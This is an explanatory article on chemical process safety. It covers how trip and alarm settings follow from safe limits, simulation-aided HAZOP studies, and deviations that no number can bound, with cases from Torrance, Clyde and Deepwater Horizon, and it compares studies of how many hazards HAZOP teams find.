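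The plant's written safe limits for Reactor 6 were its rated pressure of 75 psi and rated temperature of 355°F (179 °C). In CSB's tests the sugar started to decompose above 267°F (131 °C), and the recipe called for 300°F (149 °C). The limits were right for the steel but did not account for the reaction inside the vessel. When the pressure reached 75 psi, the cooling system could already no longer control the reaction, and about three and a half minutes remained to get people out. The plant had no alarm at that pressure. The operators had not learned what the limit meant, and they stayed to look for the fault.

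Lowering the temperature limit to 267°F would not have solved the problem, because the plant had to run hotter than that to make its product. The sugar also decomposed in normal batches, but the open vent kept the reaction under control. A pressure limit closer to the normal setting might have worked better, because the pressure rose past its 12 psi set point when the vent closed, about 15 minutes before it reached 75 psi.

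### From the safe limit back to the trip and the alarm

A trip has to act before the variable reaches the safe limit, because the variable keeps moving while the equipment responds. For a variable that rises at a steady rate, such as the level in a tank, the settings follow from two subtractions:

Trip = safe limit − (fastest rise × response time) − measurement error

Alarm = trip − (fastest rise × operator's time) − measurement error

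Suppose a tank's safe limit is 10.00 meters and its gauge can be wrong by 0.05 meters. The pump can raise the level by 0.05 meters a minute, and the trip takes 4 minutes to stop the flow, so the level can rise 0.20 meters while the trip acts. Subtracting that rise and the gauge error from the safe limit puts the trip at 9.75 meters. If the operator needs 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, the level can rise 0.75 meters in that time. Subtracting that rise, and the gauge error again, from the trip level puts the alarm at 8.95 meters.

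A HAZOP team then studies the inlet line. Under "more flow", someone points out that a second pump connects to the same line and that an operator could start both at once. The level would then rise twice as fast:

| | One pump | Two pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest rise | 0.05 m a minute | 0.10 m a minute |
| Safe limit | 10.00 m | 10.00 m |
| Rise while the trip acts | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Trip | 9.75 m | 9.55 m |
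| Rise while the operator responds | 0.75 m | 1.50 m |
| Alarm | 8.95 m | 8.00 m |

The tank, the gauge and the operator are the same as before. The study identified only a cause, but that cause determined the fill rate, which changed both the alarm and trip settings. If the site kept the old settings, the level could reach 10.15 meters before the trip stopped both pumps, even with an accurate gauge. The operator would have 8 minutes between the alarm and the trip, about half the time needed.

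Lowering the alarm by almost a meter reduces usable capacity, because the normal fill level has to stay below the alarm. Because the team calculated the limit from a list of causes, the site can consider other solutions. It could fit an interlock that prevents the two pumps from running together, which would restore the original rate and settings, or a valve that closes faster.

Each term in the formulas takes work to establish. For the tank, the rate of rise is simple to calculate. A pump that delivers 5 cubic meters a minute into a tank with a floor area of 100 square meters raises the level by 0.05 meters a minute. For other equipment, *Are Your Safeguards Fast Enough to Be Effective?*, a conference paper on response times, lists methods ranging from expert judgment and extrapolation to full models of the process. Vestal and Falin, in *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant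 Applications*, point out that different variables and types of equipment need different methods.

The response time includes the delays in the sensor, the logic that triggers the action, and the valve or switch that carries it out. Temperature sensors can be slow because heat has to reach them first. The process may also lag, for instance when hot metal keeps heating a liquid after the burner is off.

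The nuclear industry treats measurement error most formally. Guidance from ISA (2000), a professional society for automation, uses two limits: a safety limit and an "analytical limit" set short of it. If the trip acts before the variable passes the analytical limit, the variable won't reach the safety limit. Engineers therefore set the trip far enough before the analytical limit to allow for the instrument's uncertainty. That uncertainty depends on the instruments installed and the conditions around them, so a gauge in a hot or humid place may need a larger allowance.

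The tank's trip setting has no margin. If the gauge reads 0.05 meters low and the pump runs at full rate, the flow stops just as the level reaches 10.00 meters. Many engineers want more room. A note from InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, discusses a common rule of thumb that a trip should take less than half of the process safety time, meaning the time from the trip point to the harm. With one pump, the tank would need at least 8 minutes between trip and overfill, which would lower the trip to about 9.55 meters. With two pumps, the trip would be at about 9.15 meters. The note describes the rule as a judgment about how cautious to be and raises the question of its basis. Applying the rule lowers the one-pump trip as much as adding the second pump did, and the HAZOP team can't determine the right margin, even from the design data.

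Sometimes the instrument does not measure the variable that needs protecting. Gould (2025), an engineer at the contractor Fluor, describes such a case in the refining trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025). A spray of water cools steam to about 230 °C before it enters older pipework. The pipe wall where the old section begins must stay below 280 °C. If the spray fails completely, an instant trip shuts off the steam when the steam reaches 400 °C. The trip point can be higher than the pipe's limit because the steel takes time to heat up. A computer simulation of the spray failure indicated that the trip, which needs an estimated 15 to 60 seconds, would act in time.

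The same system has a second trip at a steam temperature of 280 °C, with a timer. The delay gives the ordinary controls a chance to lower the temperature by increasing the spray, which avoids a shutdown that would disrupt the whole site. If the temperature is still too high when the timer runs out, the system shuts down. Steam temperature has two trip settings because it can rise slowly after a partial fault or quickly after a total one. PTQ bases the higher setting on a failure scenario, much as the second pump determines the tank's settings.

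The formulas suit a tank better than a runaway reaction. A tank fills at a steady rate, but a reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so the fastest rise depends on when the trip acts. At the peak rate in the T2 tests, a one-second delay would let the temperature rise 39°F, almost the whole margin between normal operation and the second reaction. The real reaction would have started more slowly, but an engineer would need a model of it to know how much time there was.

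### Increasing a deviation until something goes wrong

A HAZOP team discusses "less cooling water" without deciding how much less. With a mathematical model of the plant, an engineer can reduce the flow by 5 percent, then 10, then 15, and see how large a reduction causes trouble. A group at the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava, including Ján Janošovský and Juraj Labovský, has developed this approach over many years. The group first wrote a separate model for each piece of equipment and later connected its software to Aspen HYSYS, a commercial chemical plant simulator.

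The user selects a stream, a parameter and a range of deviations. The software sends each deviation to the simulator, which calculates the state in which the plant would settle, and it then searches the results for hazards and operating problems. Janošovský, Labovský and Jelemenský (2016), in *Automated Model-based HAZOP Study in Process Hazard Analysis*, applied an early version to a unit that makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. They found these deviations:

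| Deviation | Size at which the problem appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower feed temperature | 18% | Ammonia production falls by 99.5% |
| Lower feed pressure | 40% | Ammonia production falls by 98.2% |
| Less cooling in the refrigeration unit | 11% | Ammonia yield in the separator falls by 45% |
| More hydrogen relative to nitrogen | 54% | Ammonia production falls by 97.1% |

The study calculated its percentages on the Celsius scale. The feed normally enters at 250 °C, so an 18 percent drop means a fall of 45 degrees, to 205 °C. On an absolute temperature scale the same drop would be about 9 percent, so a plant would have to express the limit in degrees.

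Production collapses suddenly because the gas leaving the reactor warms part of the incoming feed. If the feed gets too cold, the reaction gives off less heat, the next feed arrives colder still, and the reaction dies. In a larger ammonia model, Janošovský, Danko and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a Software Tool for Hazard Identification Based on Process Simulation*, lowered the feed temperature step by step and then raised it again. The reaction stopped when the temperature was 25 percent below normal, and it did not resume when the temperature returned to its design value. An operator who let the feed get too cold would therefore have to restart the reactor, not just warm the feed.

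The same study modeled a propylene glycol reactor that normally receives 37,200 kilograms of cooling water an hour. When the flow fell by 34 percent or more, the reactor's temperature passed 97 °C and much of the mixture evaporated. The lower limit for the flow is therefore roughly 24,600 kilograms an hour, a figure that a HAZOP discussion alone would not have produced.

Janošovský and colleagues entered the 97 °C safety limit themselves, rather than getting it from the simulation, because evaporation became a problem at that temperature. Their software takes such thresholds from technical specifications or the experience of the plant's staff. The model then converts the limit on the reactor's temperature into a limit on the flow of cooling water. This is useful because operators can watch and control the water flow, and it may drop before the reactor has had time to heat up.

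A simulation can also show when a safeguard makes matters worse. Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2018), in *Use of LOPA Concept to Support Automated Simulation-Based HAZOP Study*, modeled another propylene glycol reactor, which normally runs at 86 °C. They changed the flow of one ingredient, first without a temperature controller and then with one. The controller brought the reactor back to 86 °C when the flow rose by 30 or 66 percent. When the flow rose by 120 percent or fell by 17 percent, the controller worsened the disturbance, and its corrections could set off temperature swings. A HAZOP team might judge a 17 percent drop in flow harmless, especially with a working controller listed as a safeguard.

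All these runs change one thing at a time, as a HAZOP team normally does. *Monte Carlo Based Framework to Support HAZOP Study* describes a method that simulates many random combinations of deviations. It can find pairs of changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as slightly warm cooling water and a slightly high feed rate. The limit on each variable might then be safe only while the other variable stays near its normal value.

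The results depend on the model, and Janošovský and colleagues caution that an error in a single input can change them significantly. In the 2019 propylene glycol model, the simulator could not find a solution for some conditions, so it switched off the reaction and reported a reactor colder than the freezing point of its contents. An engineer would notice that error but might miss a smaller one. The model also left out how well heat passes into the cooling water, so the 34 percent figure illustrates the method and is not a limit to copy. Industry has been slow to adopt such software, as the group acknowledged in *Computer Aided HAZOP Study Implementation Bottlenecks in Chemical Industry* (Janošovský, Danko and colleagues, 2018).

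A model also contains only the reactions someone has put into it. After the T2 explosion, *Kinetic Modeling of the Reactions Involved in the T2 Explosion* reproduced the runaway with equations for the two reactions that CSB's tests had found. A model that T2 built beforehand from its own laboratory results would have contained only the first reaction, so reducing the cooling in it step by step would not have revealed the second.

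The Bratislava software uses the guide words "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". It covers changes in composition only as more or less of an ingredient already in the model, so it does not cover a deviation such as the wrong liquid in a pipe, which has no size to increase.

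## Deviations that no single number can bound

AIChE's *LOPC Survey* gives a sample worksheet row in which the deviation for the guide word "more" is fluid pressure above a "high limit", and the plant fills in the number. Rows for the wrong liquid, reverse flow, a missing ingredient or a step out of order have no such number to fill in.

Sometimes a change of kind can become a change of amount. Water in hot oil is a contaminant, but once a team knows that water is the danger, a laboratory can measure it and the plant can set an upper limit. When that doesn't work, or isn't enough, the team has other options. The usual outcomes are a measurable stand-in for the deviation, a condition that must hold before a step, a device or layout that makes the deviation impossible or harmless, and a procedure. For two common deviations they might look like this:

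| Outcome | Against reverse flow | Against the wrong liquid in a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable stand-in | A minimum pressure difference along the pipe | A permitted density range for the incoming liquid |
| Condition before a step | A valve stays shut until the pump is running | The inlet valve stays shut until a sample passes a test |
| Device or layout | A one-way valve, or no connecting pipe | A hose coupling that fits only one product |
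| Procedure | An operator closes a valve by hand when the pump stops | The driver and an operator both check the delivery papers |

### What each outcome loses

Fluid in a level pipe flows from higher pressure to lower, so a plant can prevent reverse flow by keeping the upstream pressure at least a set amount above the downstream pressure. That minimum difference is an ordinary lower limit, and engineers can work back from it to a trip and an alarm. In AFPM's *Question 24*, a 2012 discussion among refiners, an engineer from Suncor Energy describes pumps that push oil from a low-pressure drum into a reactor at much higher pressure. If the pump stops, the oil can flow back and burst equipment not built for that pressure. Suncor uses fast-closing valves that trip on very low flow or a very low pressure difference, and any one of several instruments can trigger them.

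Both readings indicate reverse flow only indirectly. An indirect measurement works only while it tracks the deviation, and it can read normal while the deviation is happening. For example, a density meter set for petrol would also read normal for any other liquid of the same density.

To guard against a step being done out of order, the limit can be a condition that must be met before the step begins. If acid must be added to water, for example, a controller could keep the acid valve shut until a gauge shows enough water in the vessel. Nobody has to work out how bad the wrong order would be, because the check only has to establish whether the water is there. But a yes-or-no check gives no early warning, and it holds only for the moment it is made, since the water could drain away after the acid valve opens.

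A one-way valve works without a reading or an operator, so it can fail without anyone noticing. Suncor often installs two of different designs in series, yet its hazard analyses often give them no credit. *Crediting Check Valves As IPLs*, a paper on testing such valves, notes that operating companies have little data on how often the valves fail or leak. Process conditions may also keep the valve from working. Chemical Processing's *Is a Check Valve Really the Right Answer* describes a refinery where a HAZOP team found that a distillation tower could have backflow if its vacuum system failed. The proposed solution was a 36-inch one-way valve in a line carrying oil at 700°F (371°C). At that temperature, some of the oil breaks down into coke, a solid that could jam the valve.

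Crawley describes a one-way valve on a refrigeration compressor that began to close against the normal flow at about −40 °C, apparently because the cold had changed the stiffness of its spring. He warns that a HAZOP study will not necessarily find badly specified hardware. A change of layout has fewer parts that can fail. One refinery in AFPM's *Question 56* has a separate low-pressure steam line for the heat exchangers that might leak oil into the steam. Oil can still leak back into that line, but it stays out of the clean steam line.

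A procedure can cover almost any deviation, including one that no instrument detects, but it depends on people carrying it out in time and on the instructions being right. For the 2015 edition of their guide, Crawley and his co-author applied HAZOP to a written procedure and found that the procedure was dangerous.

### The Clyde platform

The 1984 HAZOP study of drilling on the Clyde oil platform led to one change that engineers could size with a formula and another that gave the drillers no limit. Drillers pump a dense fluid called mud down the well, and the returning mud can carry gas. A degasser separates the two, and the mud drains out through a liquid seal, a leg of pipe that stays full so that gas cannot follow. Crawley reports that the team saw that a large inflow of gas could blow the liquid out of the seal and escape.

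This was a change of amount, "more gas", and the remedy had a size. The pressure that a seal can hold back depends on the liquid and the depth:

Pressure held back = density × gravity × depth

A seal 3 meters deep, filled with mud one and a half times as dense as water, holds back about 6.4 psi, and doubling the depth doubles that pressure. Clyde's designers deepened the seal to suit a full set of design parameters, including the likely porosity of the rock, which affects how fast gas can enter the well.

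After applying the guide word "as well as", the team also rejected the proposed two-way diverter, the device for venting shallow gas. Engineers still had a lot to calculate, including the speed of sound in a gas-liquid mixture and the pressures at different depths in the well, but they used the results to design a single vent line that replaced a vulnerable T-shaped junction. The change gave the drillers no new reading to keep within a range.

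Crawley believes the same two changes could have reduced the damage on Deepwater Horizon in 2010 and possibly saved the rig. He describes the rig's degasser as an off-the-shelf unit with no design parameters, whose seal blew when oil and gas surged up from the Macondo well. Investigations of the disaster support him only in part. According to BP's *Accident Investigation Report* (2010), the degasser was a low-pressure system with design limits, which the flow would have exceeded. Its main vent also curved downward at the top of the derrick and released gas onto the rig, which a deeper seal would not have changed.

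Crawley's point about the diverter is harder to apply, because the crew sent the flow to the degasser instead of overboard. The overboard lines, where a two-way design would matter, probably played no part. BP thinks sending the flow overboard would probably have vented most of the gas safely, but CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) concludes that the diverter might have failed anyway. Engineers had no adequate software for modeling how gas and liquid move up the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig, so nobody could calculate the flow the diverter would have had to handle.

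Sending the flow overboard also depended on a procedure. One button closed the diverter, and the crew then had to press another to change the route from the degasser to the sea. A draft procedure from 2002 listed ten further steps, such as calling the bridge to confirm the wind direction and clear boats from the area. On the night of the blowout, the riser's contents erupted onto the rig two to three minutes after the crew sealed the well at the seabed. CSB calls a ten-step procedure unrealistic in that time. Transocean, the rig's owner, now requires crews to preset the route overboard. Norway's oil industry association instead recommended removing the connection between the diverter and the degasser.

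### The explosion at Torrance

On 18 February 2015, hydrocarbons flowed backward through a unit at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, and exploded. The unit makes gasoline by mixing heavy oil with a hot powdered catalyst. CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) divides it into two sides. On the hydrocarbon side, the oil breaks down in a reactor, and the vapor passes to a distillation column. On the air side, a regenerator burns carbon deposits off the used catalyst. Gas from the regenerator then passes through an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with charged plates that spark in normal use.

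Two days earlier, a vibrating machine on the air side had tripped the unit into a standby state that ExxonMobil called Safe Park. The oil feed stopped, but hydrocarbons remained in the column and the precipitator stayed on. Two barriers were supposed to keep the hydrocarbons away from the air. One was a plug of catalyst resting on a closed slide valve between the reactor and the regenerator. The other was steam, which kept the reactor at a higher pressure than the column so that vapor could not flow back.

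Managers wanted to open the machine for inspection without shutting the unit down, so they reused a document from 2012, when the refinery had done the same job safely. It required the slide valve to be closed and the steam flow to the reactor to stay above 2,000 pounds an hour. When steam began escaping from a joint that workers had opened, a supervisor ordered the flow reduced so they could get near it. The main steam supply fell from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour, still almost four times the minimum.

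The reactor's pressure was now too low, and vapor flowed from the column into the reactor, through the slide valve and on toward the precipitator. At 8:07 a.m. a supervisor's personal gas monitor went off, but work continued. When more monitors sounded at about 8:40, operators evacuated the area and raised the steam flow. The precipitator exploded at 8:48. Four contractors needed first aid for injuries suffered while fleeing, and a large piece of debris landed within a few feet of tanks containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

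CSB's comparison of the two jobs shows how little the required conditions revealed:

| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Slide valve position | Closed | Closed |
| Main steam supply | About 7,000 pounds an hour | About 7,500 pounds an hour |
| Pressure from catalyst on the valve | About 5 psi | About zero |
| Column pressure above atmospheric | About 4 psi | About 9 to 10 psi |
| Result | No incident | Explosion |

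By 2015, six years of abrasive catalyst had worn a gap of about 16 square inches in the slide valve, so catalyst ran through even when the valve was closed. A leaking heat exchanger had also let light hydrocarbons into the column and raised its pressure. Neither change could be seen in the steam flow. By the two measures in the document, 2015 looked as safe as 2012, or slightly safer. CSB could not tell whether steam alone would have been enough in 2012, when the catalyst plug was also in place.

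The CSB found that ExxonMobil had a procedure for entering Safe Park and another for leaving it, but none for operating in it. The company had set no safe limits for that state and no conditions that would require a full shutdown. Nobody had calculated the 2,000-pound figure. When an operator asked whether it should be much higher, a supervisor said the engineers had looked at it.

CSB suggested measuring the pressure difference between the reactor and the column, with a minimum below which the unit would shut down. This would still be an indirect measure of reverse flow, but a much closer one. The existing sensors could not measure this difference accurately. The refinery already had a suitable pressure gauge for checking the catalyst plug. Engineers had used it in 2012 to confirm that the plug was there, but managers did not check the gauge in 2015.

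The refinery also had a condition that should have stopped the job. Its rules required workers to isolate equipment before opening it, and did not accept control valves, such as the slide valve, as isolation. Following these rules would have kept the joint closed while the unit was in Safe Park. Workers could also have installed a "big blind", a metal plate common in refineries, between the column and the reactor. After the explosion, the refinery set limits for the steam barrier and wrote a Safe Park procedure, according to CSB's *Factual Investigative Update* (2018).

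Three years later, on 26 April 2018, a closed slide valve also failed to keep air and hydrocarbons apart at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin. The hazard analysis had considered the valve failing open and listed a separate control system as the safeguard, but that system could do nothing about a closed valve with a hole worn in it. This time air flowed into the hydrocarbon side, and the explosion sent 36 people for medical attention. CSB's *Husky Public Meeting Presentation* (2023) notes that the refinery knew about Torrance, but its workers had not realized that flow in the other direction was possible.

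### Finding the deviation without finding a number

In 2006 an engineering firm did a process hazard analysis of the new precipitator at Torrance and found that flammable vapor could reach it and explode. The firm recommended sensors to detect the vapor and shut the precipitator down. ExxonMobil installed carbon monoxide analyzers, reasoning that any hydrocarbons would partly burn in the regenerator and produce carbon monoxide. In Safe Park the regenerator was too cool to burn the hydrocarbons, so the vapor reached the precipitator without any carbon monoxide for the analyzers to detect.

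Light naphtha, the main hydrocarbon that reached the precipitator, can explode once it makes up about 1 percent of the air by volume. That number was relevant, but the refinery had no instrument to measure the concentration there, and its next owner understood that hydrocarbon detectors could not work properly in such hot gas.

The 2006 analysis found the deviation but did not give the refinery a usable limit. On Clyde, the team found the weak diverter and needed no limit, because a different pipe dealt with the problem. A team studying an AI system that pays invoices could likewise identify "pays the wrong supplier" and have no number to set. The team might require a match with an approved list before each payment, but a fraudster's account could already be on the list.

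## How many dangerous deviations a study finds

A plant can only set a limit for a deviation that someone has thought of. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tried to measure how many of the dangerous deviations a HAZOP team finds. Their estimates range from about half to about 95 percent, mostly because they count different things and check them against different benchmarks.

### Deviations, causes and consequences

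A complete study would consider every deviation that matters, find all its causes and identify every consequence. A team can do one of these and fail at the others. A team studying the petrol tank may discuss "more level" but never think of a gauge that sticks. Another team may list the stuck gauge but expect a pool of petrol instead of a vapor cloud. Neither worksheet would contain the scenario behind the Buncefield explosion, even though each would have a row for "more level".

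Guide words are most useful for identifying deviations, because a leader can check the grid for combinations the team has skipped. *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten offshore operators by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, says the method covers deviations with a high level of completeness, but that a team can still miss a cause or consequence of a deviation it has discussed. "More pressure" prompts a team to consider pressure but does not list what could raise it. The D.D. Williamson team, for example, considered high pressure but missed decomposing sugar as a possible cause.

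People in a HAZOP study have to supply the causes and consequences from what they know, so a team can follow every step correctly and still miss something. In a 1985 Finnish thesis, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas describes the search as more like a rule of thumb than an algorithm.

Because deviations overlap, a team often gets a second chance to find a scenario. Rushton and colleagues count this as a strength but warn that the repetition becomes tedious and that bored people suggest fewer causes.

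### Checking a study against accidents

Nobody has a complete list of a plant's dangers to compare a study's findings with. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) propose three substitutes: another method that is complete within narrow limits, case histories from similar plants, and the plant's own operating experience.

They also define completeness in two ways, as the share of potential risk sources that an analysis finds or as the share of the expected loss that those sources account for. The results can differ widely. A team that finds 19 of 20 risk sources is 95 percent complete by the first definition, but only 50 percent complete by the second if the source it missed accounts for half of the expected loss.

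Taylor and colleagues use completeness together with discrimination, the proportion of suspected risks that turn out to be real. A team could score well on completeness by listing everything it could imagine, but engineers would then have to find a few real dangers among hundreds of false alarms.

The work came from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) had already examined how complete one analysis procedure was in practice, during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. The laboratory's analysts worked on the distillation unit with the manufacturer, Grindsted Products, from the design stage. Three people spent two six-hour days on the HAZOP study of the final design. Two people then spent another two days on mistakes operators could make.

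The company still added safety equipment after checks during commissioning showed a need that the earlier analysis had missed. Taylor and colleagues called their account a "half term report", since only several years of operation could show what else they had missed. They had also left repair and maintenance out of the analysis.

Accident histories allow a larger test. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They listed what had contributed to each incident and judged which of these factors an analyst would have identified by applying four methods across the plant. The methods were HAZOP, an analysis of operators' errors, an analysis of component failures and a structured review of management. Overall, the methods would have caught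 55 percent of the contributing factors:

| Where the factor lay | Share the methods would have caught |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |

Maintenance errors, design errors and wrong diagnoses of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. Nobody carried out the analyses, which weakens the test. Suokas and Pyy knew how each accident had happened and had to judge what an analyst who didn't know would have thought of. Hindsight can make a cause look obvious, so the true share may be lower.

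HAZOP on its own did better in other experiments by Suokas. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, report that HAZOP identified 89 percent of the hazards it was meant to look for and 71 percent of those in accident reports. The difference suggests that some accidents have causes outside the method's scope.

The results also depended on who did the analysis. Analysts working separately found all the same hazards in only one of three experiments. When Suokas also counted deviations and permanent weaknesses in the system, a single analysis could contain as little as half of what all the analysts had found.

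*A New Semi-Automated HAZID Method for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios* (Park, Bansod and colleagues, 2017) summarizes Kaszniak's (2010) review of 46 accident reports that the CSB published between 1998 and 2008. Kaszniak linked 21 of the accidents to process hazard analysis. In nine cases, the company had not done one. In eight, the analysis had not used the lessons of earlier incidents. The other four had "no credible hazard scenario", which could mean that the team missed the scenario or discussed and dismissed it.

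MacGregor, in *Results Matter*, summarizes the same review differently, reporting that failure to identify credible causes was the most frequent problem and that several accidents had more than one problem. The summaries may differ because Park and colleagues put each accident in a single category.

Neither version shows what share of dangerous scenarios hazard analyses miss. When a team finds a scenario and the plant prevents it, there is no accident for the CSB to investigate. A collection of accidents therefore leaves out most of the successes of hazard analysis. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that researchers who look back after an incident commonly find that teams had identified only half of the important scenarios. Those studies may have the same problem, since they also start from incidents.

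### Analyzing the same plant twice

Analysing the same plant a second time is a way to check a study without waiting for accidents. MacGregor compared three HAZOP studies from the oil and gas industry with a rival method called Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM), which starts from causes rather than deviations. Before the meeting, an analyst follows the flow through the drawings and lists how each component could fail and what mistakes an operator could make there. The team then works out the consequences.

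| Facility | Causes from HAZOP | Causes from PFFM | HAZOP total as a share of PFFM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil facility | 58 | 93 | 62% |
| Natural gas well | 67 | 119 | 56% |
| Delayed coking unit | 688 | 1,470 | 47% |

The first two rows exclude duplicates. A delayed coking unit, the most complex of the three, heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke.

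Some of the gaps in the HAZOP worksheets look serious. The teams assumed that considering the failure of individual pumps and valves also covered a power failure, but a power failure can stop several pumps at once, along with the electric heating that keeps pipes warm. Two of the three studies did not consider fire around the equipment. On the coking unit, the team missed that some pumps could overpressure equipment downstream if the flow was blocked.

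MacGregor runs an engineering firm and promotes PFFM, and the comparison favors PFFM in several ways. No PFFM team met for the oil facility or the gas well, so the figures for those two compare what a HAZOP team found in a meeting with a PFFM list written at a desk. The HAZOP teams also found causes that they would not have found from drawings, such as problems with where equipment stood or how often workers had to clean a pipeline.

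MacGregor counted causes without checking how many were dangerous. On the coking unit, 1,024 causes appeared only in the PFFM worksheets and 95 only in the HAZOP worksheets. The PFFM causes led to 111 recommendations, about one for every nine causes, and the HAZOP causes led to 27, about one for every three or four. PFFM produced more recommendations in total, but a cause that only the HAZOP team found was more likely to need action. In Taylor and colleagues' terms, PFFM may have been more complete and HAZOP more discriminating.

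MacGregor estimates that one facilitator's HAZOP studies in a single year could leave about 32 serious incidents unidentified. To reach this figure, MacGregor assumes that a tenth of the missed causes could release hazardous material and that a tenth of those lack adequate safeguards. Both fractions are estimates rather than measurements.

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOP studies, reports a much more favorable result. At several sites it had two equally expert teams study the same unit separately. Their findings overlapped by 80 percent, and each team missed 5 percent of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy does not give the number of scenarios or define "major."

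Caseley and colleagues explain how to use such an overlap to estimate what both teams missed. They borrow a method from biologists, who catch some animals, tag them, release them and see how many of the next catch have tags:

Estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

Suppose each of the consultancy's teams found 100 major scenarios and 95 were on both lists. The estimated total is 100 × 100 ÷ 95, or just over 105. The teams found 105 between them, so by this estimate they missed almost none.

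Caseley and colleagues applied the formula to two contractors competing to supply a piece of British military equipment. Both contractors used HAZOP along with checklists and experience from similar projects. Partway through the project the overlap was small, but it had grown by the end:

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by contractor 1 | 46 | 40 |
| Hazards found by contractor 2 | 40 | 41 |
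| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Found in total | 64 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 84 | 47 |

The total fell partly because the customer dropped some planned features. A different auditor matched the two lists each time and had to decide whether, for example, "human error" on one list meant the same as "inadequate training" on the other. Some of the improvement may come from the second auditor's looser matching. One contractor missed some simple hazards, such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation.

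The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, but two HAZOP teams with the same drawings and guide words tend to notice the same things. If neither team examines startup, their lists could match perfectly and the formula would estimate zero missing scenarios. The 5 percent figure shows that expert teams can reproduce each other's work, but not that they found 95 percent of the dangers.

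### Accidents in which every part works

Baybutt's 2015 critique, summarized in Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*, attributes many of the misses to the method itself. Baybutt objects that a HAZOP team starts with a deviation and works backward to a cause and then forward to a consequence, while most people find it easier to start with a cause and ask what happens next. He also objects that the method offers little guidance on finding causes and handles combined deviations, repeated deviations and reactive chemicals poorly. The orderly worksheet can hide these weaknesses by giving a false sense of security.

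Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that traditional methods assume accidents result from failed components or from deviations that lead to failures. In a plant run by software, Leveson argues, components can be dangerous in combination even when each one does what its designers intended.

Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the catalyst in a reactor and were warming the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene to restart the unit. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. The liquid level in a separation vessel also rose too high, so an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out. This trapped the gas, the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

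None of the protective equipment failed. The designers had believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, and tests had once supported this belief. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests.

A HAZOP team could in principle have found the blocked line by listing the automatic system as a possible cause of "no flow" to the flare, with "more pressure" as a consequence. But the team would have had to consider that a safeguard could cause a deviation while working correctly, and the guide words don't prompt that idea.

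Leveson's alternative is STPA, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions instead of deviations in physical variables. She calls HAZOP very powerful and concedes that most published comparisons with STPA are weak, often because the STPA teams were inexperienced. She considers the best comparison to be a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertilizer plant.

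An expert HAZOP team studied the system before startup and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The team had not identified that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close when a reactor called the methanator tripped. A separate group then applied STPA without knowing about the fire, using only information available before startup. With less than half the people and less than half the time, this group found the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant had later made.

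This is good evidence that STPA can find something an expert HAZOP team missed. It is weak evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers chose a system in which the HAZOP team had already missed an accident. A fair test would also include plants where the HAZOP team caught the dangerous scenario, to see whether STPA would miss it.

### Startup, shutdown and Longford

Many practitioners think HAZOP works well but that companies apply it to too few of a plant's operating states. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, says teams miss accident scenarios mainly because they do not study startup, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment, often because the client has not agreed to it. More than 80 percent of the thousands of HAZOP studies it has audited had this gap. It estimates that 70 to 80 percent of major accidents happen during these non-routine states. The consultancy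 says that when a good team with accurate drawings covers every state, the HAZOP report already includes the accidents that later occur.

The firm that reported these percentages leads HAZOP studies, so it has an interest in defending the method, and it does not publish the underlying data. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Rushton and colleagues found that offshore operators handled non-standard operation in different ways, and judged some of their procedures deficient. At Torrance, the unit was in a standby state for which ExxonMobil had no operating procedure.

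Leveson's examples also fit this explanation. The Moerdijk plant was restarting, and its control system, which was set up for normal operation, gave the operators little or no help. The fertilizer plant's missing safeguard mattered only during a trip. A HAZOP study of Moerdijk's startup might well have found that the line to the flare could close at the wrong time. It would have been less likely to find the source of the gas, because everyone involved believed the reaction was impossible. Covering more operating states gives a team more deviations to discuss but does not correct its mistaken beliefs about the chemistry.

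The explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Victoria, Australia, shows what can happen when a company never does a HAZOP study. On 25 September 1998, pumps that circulated warm oil through the plant stopped for hours. Without the oil, the temperature of a heat exchanger that normally ran hot fell to about −48 °C, and ice formed on the outside. Steel can become brittle at such temperatures. When operators restarted the flow of hot oil, the exchanger cracked and released a cloud of vapor, which ignited. Two workers died and eight were injured. Much of the state lost its gas supply for about two weeks.

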